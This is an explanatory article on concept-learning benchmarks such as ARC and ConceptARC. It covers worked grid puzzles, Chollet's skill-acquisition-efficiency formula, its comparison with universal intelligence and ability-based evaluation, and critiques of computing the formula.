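# Concept learning and extrapolation benchmarks for machine intelligence, and how they compare with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

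## What does a test of concept learning measure?

A concept-learning benchmark is a collection of puzzles in which a solver must work out an unstated rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a case that looks different. AI researchers use such benchmarks to find out whether a machine has grasped a rule or has only learned to recognise familiar cases. The best known is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Its first two generations, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of puzzles on coloured grids, and its third, ARC-AGI-3 (2026), consists of small games without instructions.

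By late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to *Results*, the official table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The 100% depends on software that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Under the foundation's simpler standard set-up, the best ARC-AGI-3 score was 81.2%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

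### Inside the box

Here is a puzzle in the style of ARC, invented for illustration. The solver gets three demonstrations, each a pair of small grids, before and after. Every "before" grid holds a closed box and a few loose blue squares. In the "after" grid the squares inside the box have turned red and nothing else has changed. Then comes a test grid with a box of another shape, and the solver must produce its "after" grid. One of the demonstrations and the test grid might look like this, with `#` for a wall, `b` for blue and `r` for red:

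```
demonstration, before    demonstration, after     test grid

. . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .          . # # # # . . . .
. # # # # # . b          . # # # # # . b          . # . . # . b . .
. # . . . # . .          . # . . . # . .          . # b . # . . . .
. # . b . # . .          . # . r . # . .          . # . . # # # # .
. # # # # # . .          . # # # # # . .          . # . . . . b # .
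b . . . . . . .          b . . . . . . .          . # # # # # # # .
```

To answer, the solver must see the grid as objects (a box and some loose squares) rather than as 48 separate cells. It must also notice that the blue squares all have the same colour and size, so only position can explain why some change and others stay. There are many facts about position, such as row, column and distance from the edge. Whether walls surround a square is one that sorts the squares correctly in all three demonstrations.

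But a second rule sorts them just as well. It recolours every blue square that lies below the box's highest wall, above its lowest, and between its leftmost and rightmost. As long as every box is a rectangle, this rule gives the same answers as "recolour what the box encloses", so no number of rectangular demonstrations could separate the two. The L-shaped box separates them because one blue square sits in the notch of the L, within the box's overall height and width but outside its walls. The enclosure rule turns only the two enclosed squares red, while the coordinate rule also turns this third one red.

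Enclosure is the intended rule because the puzzle's designer had it in mind, but the demonstrations don't prove it. People infer it partly because they prefer simpler descriptions. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, count this preference among ARC's priors, the knowledge a solver should have before it sees the task. Which rule is simpler depends on the solver's vocabulary, though. Enclosure is the short rule for a person who already has the notion "inside", but for a program that stores the grid as rows and columns of numbers, comparing four coordinates may well be shorter than tracing a closed wall.

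Language models do produce rules of this second sort. One puzzle that Beger and colleagues used shows a row of coloured cells, and the intended answer is the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numerals, wrote a different rule: find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest. The rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the correct output. Beger and colleagues describe it as different from what the designers meant, not as wrong. A score that counts correct outputs still gives it full credit. Researchers call it a shortcut when a system scores well in a way that bypasses the ability the test is meant to measure.

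### Concepts and how far they stretch

Psychologists have no agreed theory of concepts. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) lists half a dozen candidates, from stored examples to mental simulation. For benchmarks, it is enough to define a concept as a rule or category, such as "inside" or "same shape", that a solver can apply to cases unlike those it learned from. In the essay *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, Mitchell favours a stronger definition from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who defines a concept as "a competence or disposition for generating infinite conceptualizations of a category".

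Abstraction is the extension of a concept to new situations, including nonvisual ones. Mitchell's example is "on top of", which can describe a cat on a television or a person at the top of a social hierarchy. Grid puzzles test only spatial uses of a concept. They can test whether a solver still recognizes "inside" when a square box is replaced by an L shape, but not whether it understands what being "inside" a joke means.

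Few-shot learning is learning from a handful of examples, as in the three demonstrations above. The solver then applies the rule by interpolating or extrapolating. Suppose the demonstrations had boxes five and nine cells wide. The solver interpolates if the test box is seven cells wide, which is within that range, and extrapolates if it is 25 cells wide, which is outside it. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) uses "extrapolation" for problems with attribute values that never came up during learning. Others also use the word for longer inputs, new combinations and new settings, and this wider sense is more useful for comparing benchmarks. In either sense, whether a solver is extrapolating depends on which property is considered. An L-shaped box has a new outline but a familiar colour, so a claim that a system extrapolates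 means little unless it names the property.

### New examples or a new rule

Machine-learning researchers usually test a system by shuffling a set of examples and holding some back. Suppose a program generates 10,000 inside-the-box puzzles, all with rectangular boxes, and a system trains on 9,000 and is tested on the other 1,000. A system that had learned the coordinate rule would score 100%, and would still do so if there were a million puzzles. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) make this objection to random splits in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, arguing that a system can score well with any method that works on data of the same kind.

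Their remedy, ConceptARC, covers 16 concepts with ten hand-made tasks each, and every task has three test grids. The tasks for one concept look very different from each other. For sameness, one task keeps only the objects that share a shape, another keeps the lines that share an orientation, and a third compares two halves of a grid and copies both if they match. A solver that gets most of a concept's tasks right has probably grasped the concept, since few shortcuts would work across all ten. On "inside and outside", one of the 16 concepts, people solved 91% of the test grids in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 10%. The field has moved fast since then, so this result is a poor guide to how current models would do.

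Each ARC task has a new rule, so ARC measures whether a solver can find rules it has not met, rather than how well it understands any one concept. Moskvichev and colleagues give the example of an ARC puzzle based on counting and "greater than". A solver may answer it correctly using another strategy that happens to suit that grid, and ARC has no systematic set of counting puzzles to check whether it did.

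### The machines that take the tests

Reports of scores distinguish several kinds of model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses "base language model" to mean a general-purpose language model that answers in one pass, without extended reasoning. Elsewhere, "base model" often means a model trained only to predict text. Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem at length before it answers. It can propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations, drop it and try another.

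That work uses test-time computation, which is the computing a system does while it answers rather than during training. The amount affects the score, so a single percentage describes how a model performs with a particular amount of computation. For example, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high one.

People see ARC grids as pictures. Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can be given the same pictures, but nearly all tests of models supply the grids as tables of numerals from 0 to 9. All three reasoning models that Beger and colleagues tested did far worse with pictures than with numerals. The numerals also have an order that the colours lack, and Claude Sonnet 4's "second smallest" rule depended on that order.

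### Five design choices

Concept-learning tests differ from one another in many ways, but five choices account for most of what a score on them can mean.

| Design choice | The range | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge assumed | From basic notions of objects and number to language and schooling | Basic notions only |
| Number of examples | From one to many thousands | A few demonstrations per task |
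| Form of the answer | Choosing, constructing or describing | Constructing a whole grid |
| Access to the test tasks | From fully public to fully hidden | 800 tasks public, 200 withheld |
| Testing on people | From none to large controlled studies | No large published study until after 2023 |

**Knowledge assumed.** A comparison between a person and a machine is fair only if the puzzles draw on things both can be expected to know. Chollet relied on core knowledge, the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's term for basic notions that people seem to have from birth or early childhood: objects, small numbers, simple geometry, and agents with goals. ARC-AGI-1 assumes only the first three. In practice, puzzles can also rely on other conventions. The ConceptARC paper notes that black cells in its tasks stand for empty background, "following human conventions", which no list of core knowledge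 includes. Researchers also disagree about whether such bare puzzles can capture general abilities at all. Mitchell grants that some think those abilities develop only through much richer experience, but answers that a science has to isolate a phenomenon before it can study it.

**Number of examples.** Mitchell argues that training on tens of thousands of puzzles defeats the purpose of a test of abstraction, which is meant to measure how well a solver manages with few examples. Chollet likewise wanted a benchmark on which practice data could not secure a high score, in keeping with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. It is hard, however, to decide where to start counting examples. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that trains no weights on the ARC-AGI-3 games it plays, so it learns each game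 only from what it observes and writes down while playing. Yet the system starts from a language model with 176 billion parameters that had already learned from vast amounts of text. People also have prior training for such puzzles, which Mitchell says they get in early childhood.

A typical matrix puzzle from an intelligence test offers eight candidate answers, so a blind guess succeeds one time in eight, and the wrong options may contain clues to the right one. An ARC solver has no options to compare. It must build the output cell by cell, and only an exact match counts. With ten colours, even a 3 × 3 output has $10^9$ possible fillings, and a full 30 × 30 grid has $10^{900}$, so blind guessing is hopeless. Designers of multiple-choice tests can make the wrong options less revealing. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe a set of visual analogies in which each wrong option also completes a regular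 pattern, but not the one in the example, so a solver who ignores the example cannot tell which option is right.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. In the ConceptARC study, people had three tries per test grid, and their average accuracy ranged from 83% to 97% depending on the concept. When Beger and colleagues counted only first tries in data from that study, human accuracy was 73%.

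**Access to the test tasks.** If a benchmark's tasks are on the internet, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then recall answers it should have worked out. This problem is called data contamination. To guard against it, ARC's organisers divide the tasks into public sets, private sets that they use only offline, and semi-private sets, which they do not publish but do show to companies' models during official tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that showing the semi-private tasks to these models carries some risk of leakage. Mitchell warns that developers can gradually fit their systems even to a fixed hidden set, and recommends replacing the tasks regularly. Mitchell also wants people to write the tasks, because a system that trains on computer-generated puzzles may learn how the generator works instead of learning the concepts.

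Without human results, it is hard to know whether a machine failed because it lacks a concept or because the puzzle is obscure. Those results depend on how testers choose and score participants. For ConceptARC, Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people online and dropped 67 who failed very easy tasks or gave empty explanations. This was sensible, since giving up was always faster than trying, but it raised the average. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before launch. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, which leaves out anyone who got stuck. A model that beats this baseline has therefore used fewer actions than a typical successful player.

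## Why measure how efficiently a system learns, and not how well it performs?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced ARC, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is the output of a process, and that intelligence is a property of the process. Very different processes can produce the same output, so measuring skill doesn't show which process produced it. Because of this argument, ARC's puzzles assume little knowledge and come with few examples.

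### How developers buy skill

When a person plays chess very well, we can reasonably conclude that the person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and people learn it with the same general abilities they use for everything else. IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead got its skill from engineers, who gave it the rules, a good deal of chess knowledge and a very fast search through possible moves. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, concludes that it was the research team that defeated Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer.

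Chollet calls this "buying" skill. Developers can supply a system with built-in knowledge, as IBM did, or with data. OpenAI used data for its system that plays Dota 2, a team video game. The system practised against itself for the equivalent of tens of thousands of years, while a human professional needs a few. The extreme case is a hashtable, or lookup table. If it stores enough situations with a good response to each, it performs well whenever those situations recur, but it has no response to a new one.

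On Chollet's view, then, skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a wide range. Developers can also build skill at human intelligence tests into a program, even though these tests may look like tasks of that kind. Hernández-Orallo describes a program of under 1,000 lines that the researchers Sanghi and Dowe published in 2003, after looking at some kinds of IQ question and writing a routine for each. It averaged 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average, with scores from 59 to 112.5. Sanghi and Dowe insisted that it was not intelligent. An IQ score is informative about a person partly because people have more than a separate routine for each type of question, which nobody can assume of a machine.

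### New to the system or new to its developers

If measuring skill is not enough, one can also measure generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes four levels of it.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty in them | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game |
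| Local | New cases of a known kind | An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs |
| Broad | A wide family of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People, and to a lesser degree other animals |

Most of what machine-learning researchers call generalisation is local. A system that learns the coordinate rule from rectangular boxes generalises locally, but still fails on an L-shaped box. Chollet describes extreme generalisation as "adaptation to unknown unknowns across an unknown range of tasks and domains". *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) explains that ARC is meant to test broad generalisation, which is less demanding than extreme generalisation.

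Novelty also depends on whose experience counts. Chollet calls generalisation system-centric if the situation is new to the system, and developer-aware if it is new to both the system and its developers. The IQ program showed modest system-centric generalisation, since the particular questions were new to it. It did not show developer-aware generalisation, because the program's developers already knew the question types and had done the generalising themselves.

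Hernández-Orallo describes a similar safeguard proposed by the psychologist Douglas Detterman, then editor of the journal *Intelligence*, who wanted to give computers a purpose-made battery of IQ tests at two levels. Programmers could look at the types of test in advance at the lower level but not at the higher one, and only a computer that passed the higher level "could be said to be truly intelligent". ARC's withheld tasks serve the same purpose, since developers can't write a routine for a rule they haven't seen. The protection is only partial, because a developer who has studied 800 public ARC tasks knows that the next one will also involve small coloured grids and can prepare for what such grids tend to contain.

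### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns skills across a chosen range of tasks (the scope), given what it knew beforehand (its priors), what it encountered in training (its experience) and how much the tasks differ from that training (the generalisation difficulty). The paper also expresses each of these terms mathematically.

The mathematics uses algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. For a string $s$, the complexity $H(s)$ measures how long a program must be, at a minimum, to print $s$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. The conditional complexity $H(s \mid t)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ given $t$ as input. It is small when $t$ contains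 most of what is needed to produce $s$.

A system trains on a task and is then evaluated. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training is its curriculum, $C$. Let $\mathrm{Sol}$ be the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill in the evaluation, let $\mathrm{IS}_0$ be the system before training, and let $\mathrm{IS}_t$ be the system at step $t$. The quantities below are all fractions of $H(\mathrm{Sol})$, the length of $\mathrm{Sol}$.

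Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it begins:

$$P = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol}) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{IS}_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}$$

A system with the full answer built in has $P = 1$. Knowledge irrelevant to the task doesn't count, so a program that knows every country's capital has no more priors for chess than one that doesn't.

Experience is the relevant new information in the training data, added up step by step:

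$$E = \frac{1}{H(\mathrm{Sol})} \sum_t \Big[ H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{IS}_t) - H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{IS}_t, \mathrm{data}_t) \Big]$$

Each bracket measures how much the data at that step could shorten the remaining distance to the solution. Irrelevant data, or data the system has already learned from, adds nothing.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system would still lack if it had its priors plus the best possible summary of its training:

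$$GD = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol}, \mathrm{IS}_0)}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}$$

Here $\mathrm{TrainSol}$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Suppose a system trains on the inside-the-box puzzle with only rectangular boxes, and the evaluation includes L-shaped ones. If the coordinate rule is the shortest program that fits the rectangles, solving the evaluation requires information that this program lacks, and $GD$ is above zero. If training had included L-shaped boxes, the shortest program that fitted them might also have solved the evaluation, in which case $GD$ would be zero. Conditioning on $\mathrm{IS}_0$ makes the measure developer-aware, because whatever the developers built into the system no longer adds to the difficulty.

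With slightly simplified symbols, the formula for intelligence is then:

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks $T$ used to compare systems. The required skill level at a task is $\theta_T$, and the weight $\omega_T$ reflects how much the task matters and puts skill at different tasks on a common scale. The sum runs over the curricula that bring the system to the required level, each weighted by its probability $p_C$. For each curriculum, the fraction divides the difficulty of generalizing to the task by the information the system had for doing so.

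In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, and both start with priors of 0.2. System A has experience of 0.3 and system B has 2.3. The task's contribution is $0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0$ for A and $0.5 / (0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2$ for B. They would score equally on a skill test, but on this measure A is five times as intelligent as B for this one task.

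B's figure can exceed 1, the value that stands for the entire solution, because experience is a running total. A learner that absorbs everything relevant the first time can't accumulate more than it lacked at the start, which here is 0.8. B accumulated nearly three times that much, so it must have met the same useful information repeatedly without absorbing it. A large $E$ is therefore a sign of slow learning, and a large dataset alone doesn't necessarily produce a large $E$.

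Engineers built nine tenths of the solution into a third system, C. Its priors are 0.9, and its generalisation difficulty can be at most 0.1, because only a tenth of the solution is missing. With experience of 0.1, its term is at most $0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1$, even though its skill is the same as A's. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers the term by both reducing the numerator and increasing the denominator. The hashtable's term is zero if its training covered every situation in the evaluation, because nothing is left to generalise to.

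Chollet's formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. He notes that one might also care about efficiency in computation, time, energy or risk, but leaves those out. He intends the formula as a useful definition of intelligence for directing research, not as the one true definition.

### Universal intelligence

The best-known earlier attempt at such a formula came from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and distilled from them the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model an agent takes actions, and an environment $\mu$ sends back observations and rewards, which can never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Its universal intelligence is:

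$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within that limit, and $K(\mu)$ is the algorithmic complexity of the environment $\mu$. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum.

The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter defend it with an example from intelligence tests, in which the test-taker has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k$ from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Test designers count 10 as correct, so they treat the preference for simple rules as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial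 Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Chollet's formula also depends on shortest programs, but there simplicity determines how much a system has to learn, and people choose which tasks matter.

Deep Blue does badly on both measures. It scores low on Legg and Hutter's because it plays only chess, a single, fairly complex environment with little weight in the sum. They remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue's engineers would have to reprogram it.

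A lookup table large enough to cover a great many environments would score high on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which is based on how well an agent performs across a wide range of environments, regardless of how it works inside. The table would score close to zero on Chollet's formula. The same is true of any system whose developers built in broad competence in advance.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and Chollet's both favour learning from little data, and they differ mainly over knowledge the system starts with. Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would rank it above people for having a smaller brain. This argument concerns computing resources, which Chollet's formula also leaves out. Legg and Hutter add that their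 own measure does reflect how quickly an agent learns from past data, since a slow learner loses reward while it works out what to do.

Chollet and Legg and Hutter also disagree about scope. Chollet rejects the idea of intelligence over all possible tasks, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no method beats any other on average over every possible problem. This is a weak argument against Legg and Hutter. Hernández-Orallo points out that the theorems need conditions such as a problem and its opposite being equally probable, and a weighting that favours simple environments breaks those conditions. Chollet's other reason, that human abilities fit the world people live in, seems stronger. For example, people shown a set of points are good at finding a short route through all of them but very bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems are almost the same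 mathematically. If the aim is a comparison with people, the scope should be tasks on which human ability shows. Legg and Hutter concede that people might not score very high on universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms. They would find that result interesting, while to Chollet it would suggest that the test measures something else.

### Abilities instead of tasks

Hernández-Orallo reached much of Chollet's position five years earlier, by a different argument. He separates task-oriented evaluation, which measures performance on specified problems, from ability-oriented evaluation, which measures what a system can do or learn to do. An ability is a property that lets an individual perform well over a range of tasks. Those tasks require the ability but may require other things too, as driving requires more than spatial ability. Specialised systems need task-oriented evaluation,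 and general systems need ability-oriented evaluation. Hernández-Orallo suggests redefining the aim of AI as building machines that do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

The resemblance is close, but Hernández-Orallo would not simply divide by priors and experience to get one number. Recent work in the ability-oriented tradition produces a profile of a system's abilities instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question by how much it demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge, derives a system's ability levels from its successes and failures, and uses the question ratings to predict how the system will do on new questions and new benchmarks. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on the method, describes 18 such scales, with a language model rating each question from 0 to 5 on every scale.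 Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction share a single scale. A profile reveals little about how a system acquired its abilities, but it does make predictions that someone can check, which Chollet's formula cannot do as long as nobody can calculate its value.

### Can anyone calculate it?

The main published objection to this measure concerns its formalisation. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) finds the definition attractive but the formalisation unconvincing, because algorithmic complexity depends on the programming language in which one writes the shortest program. Textbooks treat this as harmless, since switching languages changes any complexity by at most a fixed constant. But adding a constant to both parts of a ratio can change the ratio greatly. Gurevich imagines a task whose solution has complexity 100 and for which training leaves 1 unexplained, so that its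 generalisation difficulty is $1/100$. In another language, every complexity might be greater by 1,000,000. The same task with the same training would then have a difficulty of $1{,}000{,}001 / 1{,}000{,}100$, which is almost 1, and would go from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest.

Nobody would choose such a language in practice, and Gurevich grants that one could in principle fix a sensible one with little built into it. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness. They also propose using simple reference machines, and expect the choice of machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents. That is less reassuring for ARC, because its rules are short. The shortest rule for the box puzzle depends on whether the language has a word for "inside", so the difficulty of an L-shaped box depends on it too.

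Even with a fixed language, no general procedure can compute $H$, and Gurevich shows that none can approximate it to within a fixed number of bits. If a computable function always came within $N$ bits of $H$, subtracting $N$ from it would give a computable lower bound on $H$. By a known theorem, no such bound can exceed some fixed value. The function, and therefore $H$, would then be bounded too, which is impossible because strings can be arbitrarily complex. A compression program can still give an upper bound on a string's complexity, but it can't show how much shorter the best program might be.

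Chollet could borrow Legg and Hutter's reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check for all regularities. If they defined it instead as a sequence that passes a particular list of checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, someone could build a system that passes any fixed benchmark without being intelligent, so it makes some sense to keep the definition independent of any particular test and improve the tests.

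One can also replace the incomputable quantity with a related one that is computable. A measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin counts a program's running time as well as its length. By length alone, perfect chess is simple, because a very short program can play it by searching through every possible continuation, but that program would never finish in practice. Hernández-Orallo's C-test, a set of letter series from the late 1990s, uses a variant of Levin's measure to assign each item a difficulty. For example, the series "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m", has difficulty 9. People did worse on the items with higher values, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, later tried to turn universal intelligence into something one can run, while admitting that this is not straightforward. Chollet's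 paper offers no comparable procedure for its own formula.

Gurevich doesn't think this defeats the approach, because he doesn't think the approach really depends on the mathematics, which can serve as motivation. That seems right, but without numbers the formula can't rank two real systems that differ in several respects at once, such as one with more built-in knowledge and another with more training. A test designer can still use it to decide what to control.

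### Who chooses the scope and the priors?

Even a computable version would require its user to choose how much weight to give each kind of task, and that choice can change the ranking. In another invented example, system A's term is 1.0 on grid puzzles and 0.2 on puzzles with words, while system B's are 0.4 and 0.9. If both kinds have equal weight, B scores slightly higher, 0.65 to 0.60. If grid puzzles get three quarters of the weight, A scores higher, 0.80 to 0.53. Chollet would answer that the ranking should depend on the weights, because intelligence is always relative to a scope and an honest comparison states which one. That is a fair answer, but it means that a ranking on ARC holds only for the sort of task ARC contains.

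The choice of priors raises a similar issue. ARC-AGI tasks are restricted to core knowledge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives written English as an example of what this excludes, because it would disadvantage people who don't know the language and systems that haven't trained on a lot of text. But Hernández-Orallo warns that psychologists have studied the relation between test items and abilities only in people, so the same item may not measure the same ability in a machine. He also foresaw that if experts chose tests for being hard for machines, they might have to replace the battery with a more elaborate one each time AI systems passed. ARC Prize follows the design principle "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" and is now on its third generation of tasks.

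For language models, it is unclear where priors end and experience begins, because it is unclear when to start counting examples. The relevant part of the training text counts as experience if counting starts before training, and as priors if it starts afterwards. The text is in the denominator either way, but priors also reduce generalisation difficulty, so starting after training makes the numerator smaller too. The formula does not settle which starting point is right.

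### Why not just ask whether it works?

Someone who wants a system to read X-rays may not care how it learned to do so. Hernández-Orallo says task-specific evaluation is right for applications in fields such as engineering and medicine. ARC Prize likewise calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal, and objects only to using it as a measure of intelligence.

This complaint is harder to answer because models can be copied. Each person has to learn arithmetic afresh, so slow learning takes extra time for every learner, but developers can train a model once and copy it a billion times. Even a huge training bill may then be trivial per user, and B in the first example could be the better purchase despite the experience it wasted.

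Learning efficiency matters because a system can't be trained in advance for every task. Some tasks have no data yet, and others change after the system is in use. *Just aware enough* (2026) similarly argues that success on isolated tasks is a poor guide to how a system copes with variation and change, and that information about its abilities is relevant to what it will do when things go wrong. The importance of learning efficiency depends on how often such situations arise. In a stable job with plenty of records, skill is most of what matters. Learning efficiency should matter much more in scientific research, where the problems are new by definition.

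Whether to call skill-acquisition efficiency intelligence is a separate question. Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it, though he finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. He discussed Chollet's definition with Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist with a rival concept called educability, who asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. One modest answer is the difference between someone who picks up a new game in ten minutes and someone who needs a month. That difference is real whatever we call it, and it is enough to justify a benchmark.

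### How much of the formula is in ARC's score?

The score in the 2019 version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus captures very little of a system's learning efficiency. It was the fraction of tasks for which a solver produced an exactly correct output within three attempts, and its calculation did not include priors, experience or generalisation difficulty. Chollet tried to control these factors through the design of the benchmark instead. Restricting the tasks to core knowledge should equalise priors, giving only a handful of demonstrations limits experience of each rule, and withholding some tasks ought to make some generalisation necessary.

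The test controls what is in the task but not what is in the solver, so the terms in the fraction can still differ between solvers. If the controls worked perfectly, those terms would be about the same for every solver, and the share of tasks solved would be a reasonable stand-in for the whole formula. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe the best solver from the first public competition, which had 142 hand-written grid operations built in. Another entrant could train on a million home-made puzzles. If each solved as many tasks as a person who had never seen one before, all three would get the same score. That score would hide differences like those between A, B and C in the invented example, whose efficiency differed by a factor of up to ten on the same skill.

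Chollet listed some of these gaps himself. ARC does not quantify how much generalisation its tasks require, and it scores each answer only as right or wrong. He suggested that counting the rounds of feedback a solver needs would measure skill-acquisition efficiency more directly. ARC-AGI-3 partly does this by counting actions, but the count starts at the first move of the game, so it excludes the training that produced the model.

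## What does an ARC puzzle ask, and how well do people do?

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the same format. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, each task is a small text file with two to ten demonstrations, typically three, and one to three test grids, typically one. The file stores each grid's colours as numerals, and it doesn't matter which colour goes with which numeral. Grids can be as large as 30 × 30, but most are much smaller. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives a median height of nine cells and width of ten for the 2019 collection.

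### From first look to answer

Task 007bbfb7 belongs to the public training set. The dataset *arc agi mini docs geom only* has a copy of it with every grid turned by 90 degrees, which leaves the rule unchanged. Here are one demonstration and a new grid from that copy, with dots in place of zeros:

```
demonstration, input    demonstration, output    new grid

4 . .                   4 . . . . . . . .        7 7 7
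. . 4                   . . 4 . . . . . .        7 7 7
4 . .                   4 . . . . . . . .        . 7 .
                        . . . . . . 4 . .
                        . . . . . . . . 4
                        . . . . . . 4 . .
                        4 . . . . . . . .
                        . . 4 . . . . . .
                        4 . . . . . . . .
```

The output is three times as high and three times as wide as the input. It divides into nine 3 × 3 blocks, of which three are exact copies of the input and six are empty. The copies are at the top left, middle right and bottom left, the same positions as the 4s in the input. The input therefore gives both the pattern to copy and the positions of the copies. Enlargement is a natural first guess, but it would turn each 4 into a solid 3 × 3 block, and the output has no solid blocks.

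In the new grid every position except the two bottom corners has a 7. The answer needs seven copies, with the two bottom corner blocks left empty:

```
7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7
7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7
. 7 . . 7 . . 7 .
7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7
7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7
. 7 . . 7 . . 7 .
. . . 7 7 7 . . .
. . . 7 7 7 . . .
. . . . 7 . . . .
```

The demonstration also fits a cruder rule, which always puts copies at the top left, middle right and bottom left. That rule would give three copies here instead of seven. A second demonstration with coloured cells in other places would eliminate it, which is one reason to give more than one demonstration.

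This task requires core knowledge of objects and simple geometry. The solver has to treat the small pattern as an object that stays the same when it appears elsewhere, and use geometry to copy it and to match a cell's position in the small grid to a block's position in the large one. Other tasks involve counting, with quantities below about ten. Chollet also lists goal-directedness, because some pairs of grids look like the start and end of a deliberate process, such as a line that turns at obstacles on its way to a target. He thinks it is useful for ARC but perhaps not strictly necessary.

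### No credit for a near miss

The solver has to choose the output's height, width and the colour of each cell. An answer with 80 of 81 cells right scores the same as a blank grid. If a task has several test grids, the 2019 rules require all of them to be right. Some developers track the percentage of correct cells while they work, but that percentage can be high even when the solver has not worked out any of the rule. In the invented box puzzle, returning the test grid unchanged would get 52 of 54 cells right.

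Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test grid to account for slight ambiguities and drawing mistakes, but the rules now allow two. ARC Prize (2025), in its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, explains that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and require two guesses to resolve. After each attempt, a person or a program learns at most whether the answer was right.

### Public and hidden tasks

The 2019 collection had 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private. Developers use the training tasks to learn the format and the core knowledge the tasks require. They can't see the private tasks, so they can't write the rules for those into their programs. In 2024 ARC Prize added the semi-private set of 100 tasks for testing companies' models, alongside a private set of 100 for competitions.

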